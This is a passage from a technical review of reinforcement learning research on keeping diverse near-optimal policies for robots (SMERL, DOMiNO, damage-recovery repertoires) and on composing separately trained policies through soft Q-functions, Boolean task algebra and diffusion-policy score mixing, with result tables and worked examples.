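In a simple test, a point had to travel between opposite corners of a square arena. SMERL's policies took clearly different paths. Plain SAC had the same number of z values, but nearly all its trajectories followed one straight line, which a single obstacle could block. As in Rietz and Stork's task, the entropy bonus varied the actions without producing an alternative route.

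The main tests used three simulated robots. HalfCheetah had to run to a goal, while Walker and Hopper had to move at a set speed. The robots trained without disturbances. The researchers then put an obstacle in the way, pushed one joint for a few time steps, or switched off some of the motors, and increased each disturbance in stages.

SMERL was compared with four main baselines. Two were versions of SAC, one with a single policy and one with five values of z but no diversity reward. SAC+DIAYN added the diversity reward to every episode, however well the agent performed. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trained a single policy while an opponent learned to disrupt the robot by pushing it. Every method with five policies got one trial per policy.

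SMERL did at least as well as both versions of SAC on all three robots and all three kinds of disturbance. SAC+DIAYN beat SMERL on Walker with motor failure and, to some degree, on Walker with an obstacle. RARL withstood forces and motor failures better than single-policy SAC, but it did worse with obstacles, which are unlike the pushes it trained against. It also needed five times as much experience as the other methods. Under the largest disturbances, every method failed in most tests.

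These results are averages over only three seeds. The team also tuned SMERL's margin and diversity weight on HalfCheetah with a low obstacle, one of the conditions later used in the comparison. A margin of 10% of the best return gave more robust policies than the wider margins. Some of SMERL's lead over single-policy SAC came from having five attempts, because SAC with five policies also beat SAC with one in every test except HalfCheetah with an obstacle. SMERL's smaller lead over five-policy SAC is the better measure of what the diversity reward adds.

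The returns of the individual policies show more directly why it helps to have several to choose from. The table gives these returns for HalfCheetah under a push, from one training run. The reward is minus the distance to the goal, so returns closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
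| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,759 | −914 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 was the best in training but scored −424 under a force of 300, while policy 1 scored −223. Under forces of 500 and 700, the best was policy 3, which had been the worst in training. The difference was even clearer in Hopper, where the best training policy fell from 664 to 191 under a force of 90, while another policy scored 631 in training and 635 under that force. In both cases, an agent that had kept only its best training policy would have scored much lower than one that could switch to another.

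With obstacles, HalfCheetah gained nothing from the choice. Policy 5 was best in training and at every obstacle height, and its return hardly changed.

### Other ways to keep policies apart

SMERL needs an estimate of R* to apply its threshold, so Kumar and colleagues first trained an ordinary SAC agent on each task and used its return. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) removed this step in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*. DOMiNO, short for "diversity optimization maintaining near optimality", trains a set of policies together, one of which receives only the task reward. The running average of that policy's return serves as the estimate of R*, and in the adaptation tests the other policies had to reach 90% of this estimate. Each policy has its own Lagrange multiplier, which balances task reward against diversity. The weight on the task reward rises while the policy's return is below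 the threshold and falls while it is above.

DOMiNO has no discriminator. It describes each policy i by a vector ψᵢ, the average of measurements such as joint positions and velocities over the states that the policy visits. The diversity reward is

d(s,a) = φ(s,a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where φ(s,a) holds the measurements at the present step and j is the policy whose average is closest to that of policy i. If policy i holds its left foot slightly higher than its nearest neighbour does, each step with the left foot high earns it a little more, and the two drift apart. SMERL's reward stops growing once the discriminator is certain, which may happen while two gaits still differ by a few centimetres. DOMiNO's reward grows with the distance, and one version of it lets the user set a target distance at which the reward falls to zero.

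Zahavy and colleagues used DOMiNO to train ten policies that made a simulated walker stand or walk, then changed its body or surroundings in five ways. They gave each policy ten trials and ran the best one for 40 more. Over 20 seeds, DOMiNO matched an ordinary single policy under small changes and scored 1.5 to 2 times as much under large ones. The team chose its settings based on the policies' diversity in training, not their performance in the changed conditions, which makes the result more convincing than SMERL's. SMERL's threshold rule also produced useful sets when DOMiNO's diversity reward replaced the discriminator, but only after careful tuning. The diversity weight that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity for other set sizes.

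Rietz and Stork restrict the agent's actions rather than changing its reward. The agent learns its policies one after another, and each new policy may only take actions that are unlikely under all the earlier ones. This requires neither an estimate of R* nor a weight on diversity. But the rule applies in every state, so it could forbid the only safe action on a ledge that every route must cross.

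When Rietz and Stork's agent gets stuck, it goes back a few steps, follows an alternative policy for a while and then returns to its usual one, rather than spending a whole episode on each policy. They compared this method with random actions in a simple navigation task, where it got the agent past blocked paths, although they set the number of steps by hand.

All of these methods reward or require policies that behave differently in training. *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer, 2021) looks for differences in the network weights instead. Suppose a robot has two sensors that both measure its speed, and one policy relies on the first sensor while another relies on the second. The robot could move identically under both policies in training, so no discriminator could tell them apart, but if one sensor fails, only the policy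 that uses the other sensor keeps the robot walking.

Their main method learns two complete sets of network weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and treats every mixture of them as a policy:

θ = z θ₁ + (1 − z) θ₂

During training, the algorithm draws z at random between 0 and 1 and uses PPO to raise the average return along the line. A penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between θ₁ and θ₂ keeps the two ends from becoming the same network. To adapt, the agent tries evenly spaced values of z and keeps the best. The table compares this line of policies with a single policy and with DIAYN+R, which adds a diversity reward to the task reward. The scores are average returns over ten seeds, with ten policies to choose from and action sampling switched off.

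| Task | Number of changed versions | Single policy | Line of policies | DIAYN+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 7,697 | 10,589 | 9,680 |
| Ant | 15 | 3,338 | 4,031 | 3,759 |
| MiniGrid mazes | 6 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.248 |
| CartPole | 6 | 143 | 150 | 168 |

On Ant, another latent-conditioned method scored 4,020, practically the same as the line. DIAYN+R did best on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Gaya and colleagues point out that the cart can do this equally well further left or further right, so the policies can look different without lowering the return. On Ant, pushing DIAYN+R's policies to look more different did lower its return in training, from 7,739 with a diversity weight of 0.1 to 4,430 with a weight of 10. The line's return stayed near 7,650 over the same range of penalty weights.

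The policies on the line behaved differently from one another, although nothing rewarded them for it. A classifier identified which of five policies had produced a trajectory with 82% accuracy in training conditions and 87% accuracy in changed ones.

Gaya and colleagues left SMERL out of this comparison because its threshold requires the return of a whole episode, which is poorly suited to PPO, and because SMERL showed no advantage over a well-tuned DIAYN+R in preliminary experiments. This conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' results, in which SMERL usually did at least as well as SAC+DIAYN. The two teams used different training algorithms, and the results of summing task and diversity rewards depend heavily on how the two are weighted, so tuning could explain much of the disagreement.

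### Repertoires for damaged robots

Several years before SMERL, roboticists showed that stored alternatives can help a robot adapt, without using an entropy bonus. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 gaits, each a fixed rhythm of the joints described by 36 numbers. They sorted the gaits by the share of time that each leg spent on the ground, in five steps from never to always, and searched in simulation for the fastest gait of each kind. The search took millions of simulated trials, but it has to be run only once for each robot design.

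Testing all 13,000 gaits after an injury would be impractical, so the robot starts with the speeds that the simulation predicts and treats them as uncertain. It tries a promising gait, measures the real speed and corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on a missing leg fails, the robot also lowers its predictions for other gaits that use the leg and chooses its next trial from elsewhere in the map. It stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any other gait.

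Cully and colleagues ran 240 such experiments on the physical robot. The table gives the median speed after adaptation, in metres per second, next to that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
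| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically recovered in eight trials, which took about a minute. A robotic arm, tested with 14 different combinations of broken joints, usually recovered in under 30 seconds. The map was essential, because the same kind of search found no working gait when run directly on the 36 numbers.

This is the strongest evidence that a repertoire helps, because it comes from real hardware and damage that nobody had simulated. Each gait is a fixed movement, though, so the result is not evidence for stochastic policies. The map also has no margin, so it keeps the best gait of every kind, even those that are slow on a healthy robot. After the robot lost a leg, the good gaits included many that hardly used that leg. SMERL's 10% margin might have excluded such gaits from the start.

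Later work complicates this argument for keeping slow gaits. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a real four-legged robot build its own repertoire of 4,096 skills from five hours of experience, without a simulator. Their method, URSA, describes each skill by two numbers that a network extracts from the robot's posture. After damage, the robot searches the repertoire much as Cully and colleagues' robot did.

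URSA outperformed both a single-behaviour learner and DOMiNiC, a method related to DOMiNO that keeps eight near-optimal policies, in 5 of 9 kinds of simulated damage and 3 of 5 kinds on the real robot. Each real-robot result comes from two training runs. In simulation, URSA's wide repertoire worked better than DOMiNiC's small near-optimal set when an upper-leg joint failed, but worse when whole legs failed.

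Grillotti and colleagues attribute part of URSA's difficulty with severe damage to its use of one network for all its skills. Many of the skills shared a similar gait and relied on the same limbs, so a single broken leg could impair them all. Thousands of stored skills may therefore include only a few real alternatives.

In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) compared their own method, QDAC, with SMERL, DOMiNO and three evolutionary algorithms over ten seeds. No method did best in every test. A version of QDAC that learns a model of the world got a simulated humanoid over the highest hurdles. PPGA, an evolutionary method that uses PPO, coped best with a failing knee motor, although QDAC kept the humanoid walking even when the motor gave no power. When gravity changed, PPGA and DOMiNO did slightly better than QDAC's model-based version, and the basic version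 could not adapt.

A collection of policies can be useful even if most of them fail when conditions change. *AutoQD* (2025) counts how many policies in a collection still reach 70% or 90% of the best original return after a robot's mass changes. Many do badly, as expected, and the aim is only for some to remain much better than the rest. Skills can also transfer from simulation to a real robot, as *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) shows with a four-legged robot, though this is easier than recovering from damage.

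### What the choice costs

Each trial takes an episode under the new conditions, and the agent may fall if the trial fails. The number of trials varies widely between methods. SMERL used five episodes, DOMiNO 100 and the six-legged robot about eight. In Gaya and colleagues' experiments, more trials brought only small gains. With HalfCheetah's feet made smaller, the best of five policies on the line scored 8,283, the best of ten 8,805 and the best of twenty 8,794.

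One trial per policy may be too few when returns vary by chance. Suppose two policies have average returns of 10 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 2 across episodes. The agent picks the worse policy 36% of the time after one trial each, and 13% of the time after ten trials each. The agent also has to measure its return to compare the policies. A robot can measure its own walking speed with a camera, but in many real tasks nobody supplies a reward after training.

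The near-optimal threshold also has a drawback, which DOMiNO reduces but doesn't remove. *Trajectory First* (2025), which builds on DOMiNO, identifies the estimate of the best achievable return as key to learning. The policies lose their diversity if the estimate rises too quickly, because they have to concentrate on the task, and they learn inefficiently if it rises too slowly.

Choosing among stored policies doesn't help if they all fail, as all five HalfCheetah policies did under a force of 900. If each of five policies had an independent 20% chance of surviving a change, at least one would survive 67% of the time, but the chance would stay at 20% if all five depended on the same leg or the same fire door. A diversity reward is calculated only from the training conditions, so it can't identify which differences will matter later. For example, five policies that hold the left foot at different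 heights would satisfy the reward but would all fail if the left leg failed.

Other recent methods adapt a single policy. *FADA* (2026) improves a humanoid robot's policy using a small set of recordings made under the new conditions, and needs no reward there. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) uses no trial episodes. It learns a compact description of the dynamics and gives it to the policy as an extra input, so that a heavier robot can brake differently from a light one. Both methods seem better suited than a stored set of solutions to changes such as extra weight or less friction, where the robot needs to slightly adjust what it already does. But a description of the dynamics is of little use when a corridor is blocked and the policy has never learned another route.

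## Can policies trained separately be combined to do a new task?

Composition combines what an agent learned on other tasks into a policy for a task it never trained on, such as stacking a block while avoiding an obstacle. Without it, an agent with a stored set of policies can only pick one of them. An exact rule has existed since 2009 for new tasks that require either of two old tasks. The usual rule for tasks that require both at once is an approximation, and some researchers have argued that it works only if the policies have high entropy.

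### Either task will do

Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with a charger at one end and a repair bench at the other. It has learned two soft Q-functions, one for reaching the charger and one for reaching the bench. Each predicts future reward plus an entropy bonus. The new task is to reach either one of the two places.

The two functions combine exactly if every move succeeds and there is no discounting. The soft Bellman equation is then

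Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log Σ exp(Q(s′,b)/α)

where the sum runs over the next actions b. Writing Z for exp(Q/α) turns this into

Z(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) Σ Z(s′,b)

The logarithm has gone and the equation is linear, so a weighted sum of two solutions is also a solution, provided that both tasks give the same rewards along the way. Here they do, because a step costs the same wherever the robot is heading. The tasks differ only in the reward at the end. The weighted sum therefore solves a third task, with the final reward

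r = α log( w₁ exp(r₁/α) + w₂ exp(r₂/α) )

This is a smoothed maximum. Suppose one task gives a reward of 10 at the charger and 0 at the bench, and the other gives 0 at the charger and 10 at the bench. At temperature 1 with weights of ½, the third task gives a reward of 9.3 at both ends of the hallway.

The exact result comes from Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009). His agent starts from "passive dynamics", which describe how the system moves without control. It can change the probabilities of the next state, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the passive ones. The optimal controller for the combined task mixes the old controllers, each with a share proportional to w exp(V/α) at the current state. If the soft value of the robot's position is 8.5 for charging and 7.5 for repair, the charging policy gets a share of 0.73. If somebody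 pushes the robot toward the bench and the values become 7 and 9, that share drops to 0.12. Similarly, Todorov's simulated arm went to one of two targets depending on where it started, and could switch if something disturbed it on the way.

Separately trained policies can be combined only under strict conditions. All the tasks must have the same dynamics, running costs and set of end states. The agent must also be able to influence whatever the noise affects, which means that controls and noise must act in the same subspace. Todorov's research group at the University of Washington calls this the key restriction.

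A lift that stops at a random floor violates this condition. Suppose the charger is on one floor and the bench is on the other, and reaching each gives a reward of 1 in its own task. Taking the lift has a value of ½ in either task, since the robot arrives at the right floor half the time. The stairs lead to an old station that gives a reward of 0.8 in both tasks. A robot that combines the two value functions by taking the maximum will choose the stairs, even though the lift has a value of 1 when either goal will do, because it always reaches one of them.

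Todorov also needed to know the dynamics in advance. For the arm, he divided the possible positions and speeds into about 20 million states and solved the linear equation in under two minutes. He also showed that a family of tasks may need few components. In a problem with 4,163 possible exit points, a combination of 70 components closely matched the directly computed solution except near the boundary.

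In *Will it Blend?* (2018), van Niekerk, James and colleagues extended the rule to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, where neural networks can learn the Q-functions from experience. They assumed deterministic dynamics and tasks whose rewards differ only at the end. They tested this in a simple video game where an agent sees an image of the screen and collects coloured shapes. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. The combined function sent the agent along the shortest path to any object of either colour, with no further training.

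Their theory also shows that this kind of composition does not depend on entropy. As the temperature falls to zero, the smoothed maximum becomes an ordinary one, and the best Q-function for "A or B" is the larger of the two old ones. The purple-or-blue experiment used the zero-temperature version. Weights matter only when the temperature is above zero, where a user can set them to make the agent favour beige squares over purple circles, for example.

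Van Niekerk's team found it hard to learn a policy with several peaks directly. Too much entropy regularisation made the policy extremely random, and too little left it with only one peak. It was far easier to learn a single-peaked value function for each task and then combine them. This suggests that storing alternatives separately may be more practical than relying on one entropy temperature to keep them all.

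### Both tasks at once

For a robot, "reach the target or avoid the obstacle" is a poor instruction, because standing still satisfies it. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, therefore looked for a way to do both. They gave the new task the average of the two old rewards and approximated its soft Q-function by the average of the old ones:

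Q_avg(s,a) = ½ Q₁(s,a) + ½ Q₂(s,a)

Suppose a robot can move in four diagonal directions and has one policy for going left and another for going up. At temperature 1, averaging the Q-functions gives the last column:

| Action | "Go left" | "Go up" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-up | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Left-down | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Right-up | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Right-down | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

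Each policy is proportional to exp(Q), so averaging the Q-functions means multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root. This gives 0.45 for left-up, 0.15 for each of the mixed directions and 0.05 for right-down. Dividing these by their sum, 0.80, gives the combined policy. Adding the Q-functions instead of averaging them has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature, and would raise the probability of left-up to 0.81.

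The sum of 0.80 measures how far the policies overlap. It would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they had no action in common. The Rényi divergence of order ½ turns it into a distance:

D(π₁‖π₂) = −2 log Σ √( π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s) )

Here the divergence is −2 log 0.80, or 0.45.

Averaging tends to overestimate what the agent can earn. Q₁ is the value for an agent that will pursue only the first task from then on, and Q₂ is the value for one that will pursue only the second. A single agent may not be able to do both. In any later state, the soft value computed from Q_avg is lower than the average of the two old soft values by half the divergence, which is 0.22 in the example. Haarnoja and colleagues add up these shortfalls over the future. Their lemma says that the true optimal soft Q-function Q* for the averaged reward lies between two limits:

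Q_avg(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) ≥ Q_avg(s,a) − C(s,a)

C(s,a) = γ E[ ½ D(π₁‖π₂) + max over a′ of C(s′,a′) ]

The divergence is the one at the next state s′. The paper's main text leaves out the ½ that appears in the appendix proof, so the main-text version is correct but looser. The equation for C has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation with disagreement as the reward. Its solution is the total disagreement an opponent could cause by steering the agent to the states where the policies differ most.

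The lemma limits the error in the Q-function. A theorem then limits the regret, which is how much value the agent loses by following the combined policy instead of the best one. The loss is at most L, where

L(s,a) = γ E[ C(s′,a′) + L(s′,a′) ]

and the combined policy chooses a′. If the divergence were 0.45 in every state and γ were 0.99, C would be about 22 and L about 2,190. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so this limit would be useless in practice. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is probably quite loose. Its value lies in showing what to aim for, which is policies that agree, or that leave open whatever the other task needs to decide.

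Haarnoja and colleagues also use this to argue for entropy. Suppose the "go left" policy always moves left-down and the "go up" policy always moves right-up. Both do their own task perfectly, but they have no action in common, so their divergence is infinite and the guarantee disappears. They conclude that deterministic policies are poorly suited to composition.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the method averages Q-functions rather than policies. The Q-function for going left may give left-up the same value as left-down, even if the policy always picks left-down. An infinite divergence removes the guarantee, but the combination may still work. Guarantees also aren't limited to soft Q-functions. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) gives upper and lower bounds on the optimal value function for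 a broad class of ways to combine tasks, with or without entropy, and a bound on the regret.

### Pushing cylinders and stacking blocks

Haarnoja and colleagues tested the averaging rule with a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder across a table. They trained separate policies to push it to the left, middle or right, regardless of its other coordinate, and one to push it to the bottom. Combining the bottom policy with any one of the others should push the cylinder to a specific point.

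They compared soft Q-learning with two deterministic methods, DDPG and normalised advantage functions (NAF). NAF restricts the Q-function to a quadratic in the action, so a formula gives the best action directly. The table shows the average final distance from the target, first for a policy trained on the new task itself and then for a combined policy.

| Target | Soft Q-learning, trained / combined | DDPG, trained / combined | NAF, trained / combined |
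|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-left | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.16 |
| Bottom-middle | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.02 |
| Bottom-right | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.43 |

With soft Q-learning, the combined policies were at least as accurate as policies trained directly on the new task, and extracting them from the averaged Q-function took almost no time and required no new experience. In one case, the policy for one coordinate had never pushed the cylinder near the intersection, but the combined policy still pushed it there.

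DDPG's Q-functions combined well too. In all three cases the combined DDPG policy came closer to the target than the DDPG policy trained directly for that target, and at bottom-right it beat soft Q-learning. The average errors of the combined policies were 0.12 for soft Q-learning and 0.13 for DDPG, a difference much smaller than the spread of the results. This weakens the case that composition needs entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues write that DDPG's Q-functions combine reasonably on simple problems like this one, although their bound doesn't cover DDPG. NAF was unreliable, with the best result of all at bottom-middle and the worst at bottom-right.

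The team then trained a real Sawyer robot, an arm with seven joints. Soft Q-learning took about ten minutes to learn to reach a given point, while DDPG and NAF took much longer and varied more over three runs each. Soft Q-learning also learned to press one Lego block onto another. It first succeeded after half an hour of training, and after two hours the finished policy succeeded in all 20 trials.

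To test the stacking policy's robustness, the researchers forced the arm into positions far from any it normally passed through. The arm recovered every time and eventually stacked the blocks. The researchers credit this to the varied exploration that comes with maximum entropy training. But they didn't report giving a DDPG or NAF policy the same pushes, and any policy that reads the joint angles at each step can correct itself to some extent, so the test doesn't show that entropy caused the robustness.

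In the composition test, an obstacle stood in the way of stacking, and a second policy was trained to avoid it. Each policy had ten attempts at stacking. The avoidance policy brought the block close but never stacked it. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still succeeded in three attempts. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten.

This is a striking result for a real robot, but the task was well suited to averaging. The avoidance policy was also rewarded for moving toward the target block, so the two policies were similar along most of the route. The team did not report combining DDPG policies on the real arm, where a difference might have appeared.

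### Where averaging fails

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, looked for tasks where the averaging rule fails. On an eight-by-eight grid, averaging worked well for the compatible tasks "left" and "up". For "left" and "right", the averaged policy didn't consistently move toward either side and did badly.

An older method handles the second case well. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) works out how much each stored policy would earn on the new task and rates each action by the best of these values:

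Q_GPI(s,a) = max over i of Qⁱ(s,a)

Qⁱ(s,a) is the value, under the new reward, of taking action a in state s and then following policy i. Q_GPI(s,a) is the largest of these values across the stored policies. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q_GPI earns at least as much as it would by following any one of the stored policies. This theorem does not require an entropy term in the objective. Hunt and colleagues proved a MaxEnt version, in which the agent samples actions in proportion to exp(Q_GPI/α).

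To find Qⁱ without trying every policy on the new task, the agent can store "successor features", the total of each basic reward that it expects to collect under each policy. If it expects to collect 6 points of reward A and 2 of reward B under a policy, that policy's value for an equal mix of the two is 4. But the agent must observe both rewards during training, whichever task it is learning.

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) does well at combining "left" and "right" because the best solution is close to one of the old policies. It does less well at combining "left" and "up", where it often misses chances to satisfy both.

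Hunt and colleagues also designed a "tricky" task on which both methods fail. In the bottom-left corner of the grid, each task gives a reward of 1 at a place where the other gives nothing. In the top-right corner, both give 0.75 at the same place. If the new task's reward is the average of the two, each place at the bottom left is worth 0.5 per step and the one at the top right is worth 0.75. Both stored policies go to the bottom left. Averaging rates that corner at ½(1 + 1) = 1, double its true value. GPI correctly rates each policy at 0.5, but it doesn't send the agent to the top right because neither policy goes there.

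Their solution, divergence correction, learns exactly how much averaging overestimates. For a new reward with weight b on the first task and 1 − b on the second, the correction solves

C(s,a) = −αγ E[ log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp(−C(s′,a′)/α) ]

and the optimal soft Q-function is

Q*(s,a) = b Q₁(s,a) + (1 − b) Q₂(s,a) − C(s,a)

With b = ½, α = 1, no discounting and no disagreement further ahead, the formula gives the 0.22 from the diagonal-moves example. The earlier lemma takes the maximum of C over the next actions, as if an opponent chose them, so it gives only a bound. The new formula is exact because it gives less weight to actions that lead to large disagreements, which a sensible agent will avoid. In the tricky task, the policies disagree strongly only near the bottom-left corner, so the correction lowers the value of going there and the agent goes to the top right.

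The correction satisfies its own recursive equation, as does the error in any estimate of a value function. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) observes that this error is itself the optimal value function of another task with a suitable reward. The paper uses this to give a new proof of van Niekerk's "or" rule and to extend it.

Divergence correction is the clearest case of entropy making composition easier. Its proof recovers each policy's Q-function from the logarithm of its action probabilities, which is impossible if most of those probabilities are zero. Unlike the "or" rule, divergence correction works with random dynamics and with rewards that differ anywhere. But the agent has to train another network for each pair of policies, which it can do with old experience. The correction is much harder to estimate for more than two policies.

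Hunt and colleagues built versions of the tricky task for four simulated bodies. They also compared the methods with a network that takes b as an input and learns the Q-function for every mixture directly. Training this network again requires observing both rewards.

| Body | Averaging | GPI | Network for every mixture | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving on a plane | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |
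| Jointed arm | Mostly settled for one reward | Mostly settled for one reward | Mostly reached for the shared reward | Best |
| Jumping ball | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Four-legged "ant" | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |

Divergence correction was the only method that did well on all four. When the ant had two goals that it could not reach together, averaging left it somewhere between them, while divergence correction did as well as GPI. The team ran only three to five seeds per task and designed the tasks to make the older methods fail. All the methods used MaxEnt policies, so the experiments don't compare MaxEnt policies with deterministic ones.

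### A true "and"

Even the policy that maximizes the average reward may not do both tasks. If the shared place in the tricky task gave a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.75, the best policy for the average would go to the bottom left, collect one reward and ignore the other. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) therefore defines "and" as a task whose reward for ending in a given state is the smaller of the two original rewards. For "or", it is the larger. For "not", it is the highest possible reward plus the lowest, minus the original one.

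Ordinary Q-functions don't contain enough information for this. Suppose an agent has learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares, and must now collect a blue square seven steps away. A blue circle and a beige square are each one step away. The reward is 1 for the right object and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each step. The Q-function for "blue" gives the value of going to the blue circle, the nearest blue object, and the one for "square" gives the value of going to the beige square, so neither holds any information about the blue square.

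Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agent learns a separate value for each possible goal, including goals that are useless in the current task. In the example these are:

| Goal | "Blue" | "Square" | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Beige square | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Blue square | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent takes the minimum for each goal and then heads for the goal with the highest result, the blue square. If it used the average instead, it would pick up one of the wrong objects. Van Niekerk and colleagues saw something similar when they averaged Q-functions for the same pair of tasks. Their agent behaved sensibly overall but suboptimally near beige squares.

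Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" are all exact when dynamics are deterministic and the tasks' rewards differ only at the end. In a grid with four rooms, an agent learned two tasks, reaching either top room and reaching either left room. It could then solve all 16 logical combinations of the two, such as "top or left but not both". With 40 goals, it needed to learn 7 base tasks, while a method with only "or" needed 40. The agent has to learn a value for every goal, which took more experience than learning an ordinary Q-function, but only by a constant factor. In tests with random dynamics and rewards along the way, the combined policies were still optimal or close to it.

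None of this uses an entropy bonus, and the final policy simply takes the best action. For tasks with a clear list of goals, storing more detailed values seems a better way to compose policies than making them more random. It is less clear how to apply the method to a continuous requirement such as "keep away from the obstacle", which has no single end state.

### Combining diffusion policies

Since 2025, much of the work on composition has used diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce an action. Most learn by imitating human demonstrations, not from reward, and have no entropy bonus. Their randomness comes from the starting noise and the variety in the demonstrations.

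At each step, a diffusion policy estimates the score, the direction in which an action's log-probability rises fastest. Two policies can combine by taking a weighted average of their scores:

score = w · score₁ + (1 − w) · score₂

This closely resembles averaging soft Q-functions. In a MaxEnt policy, log-probability is Q/α plus a constant, so averaging the slopes of the log-probabilities equals averaging the slopes of Q/α. With w = ½, the target is again the square root of the product of the two policies. The match is only approximate for diffusion, because adding noise to the product of two distributions gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying them.

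Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, tried this with policies trained using different teams' methods. They tested weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the weight with the highest success rate. The table shows some results for a policy that takes camera images as input and one that takes a three-dimensional point cloud.

| Task | Camera policy | Point-cloud policy | Best mixture |
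|---|---|---|---|
| Six two-armed tasks, average | 46% | 65% | 70% |
| Placing an empty cup | 42% | 62% | 86% |
| Hammering a block | 0% | 76% | 61% |
| Placing bottles (real robot) | 7 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Cleaning a table (real robot) | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The mixture usually beat both policies if each was reasonably good by itself. When one policy never succeeded, as in hammering, mixing it in only made performance worse. Small gains may be partly due to luck, since the search keeps whichever weight scored highest.

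Both policies had trained on the same task, and the mixture did it more reliably, so these results don't show that combining policies lets a robot do a new task. Cao and colleagues' theory explains the improvement. If two estimates of the same score have different errors, some average of them is at least as accurate as the better one. They also tried "and" and "or" rules that recompute the weights at every denoising step. Two weak policies that averaged 39% and 30% over four tasks reached 65% with "and" and 64% with "or". The results are probably so similar because, when both policies do the same task, "this task and this task" means the same as "this task or this task".

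Other researchers train the components together and hope that each will learn a different part of the job. *Learning to Be Different* (Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this often doesn't happen. In a policy with four components, the average cosine similarity between their outputs was about 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction, so the four were effectively copies of one component. Training had scored only their sum, so nothing encouraged them to differ.

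Laprevotte and colleagues added a penalty on overlap between the components' outputs. This penalty can be compatible with Haarnoja's bound, which favours policies that overlap. The "go left" and "go up" policies satisfy both, because each strongly affects one direction and leaves the other open. They therefore contribute different things but still have good actions in common.

In a simple navigation task on a plane, the penalty produced almost exactly this division, with one component for horizontal movement and one for vertical. The components could then do tasks they had not trained on. A single component solved problems along one axis 97% of the time, compared with 16% without the penalty. With a stronger penalty, applying a component along each of three axes solved 99% of three-dimensional problems, compared with none.

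The benefits were smaller on realistic tasks, which tested the whole policy on the jobs it had trained for. Average success on seven simulated kitchen tasks rose from 17.8% to 23.2%, but on seven easier tasks it fell slightly, from 56.1% to 55.3%. With four components and a mild penalty, success on two-part tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and then closing it, rose from 15.3% to 23.1%. Flipping a cup with a real robot arm, the policy succeeded in 19 of 25 attempts with the penalty and 15 without it.

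Components still seem to need some extra training for more complicated new tasks. *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a policy for two-armed robots that switches between reusable skills and activates only a few at a time. After learning from a few examples of each new task, it succeeded 38% of the time on average, compared with 13% for an ordinary diffusion policy and 31% for the best alternative.

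## What does theory guarantee about robustness, and what does it rule out?

Switching or combining policies helps only if the agent finds out that the rewards or the dynamics have changed. A robust policy still earns a good return after such a change, even if the agent doesn't know about it and keeps using the same policy.

Robust reinforcement learning treats this as a game. The agent commits to a policy π. An imagined adversary studies the policy and then picks a changed reward function r̃ and changed dynamics p̃ from the robust set, which is the collection of changes it may make. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

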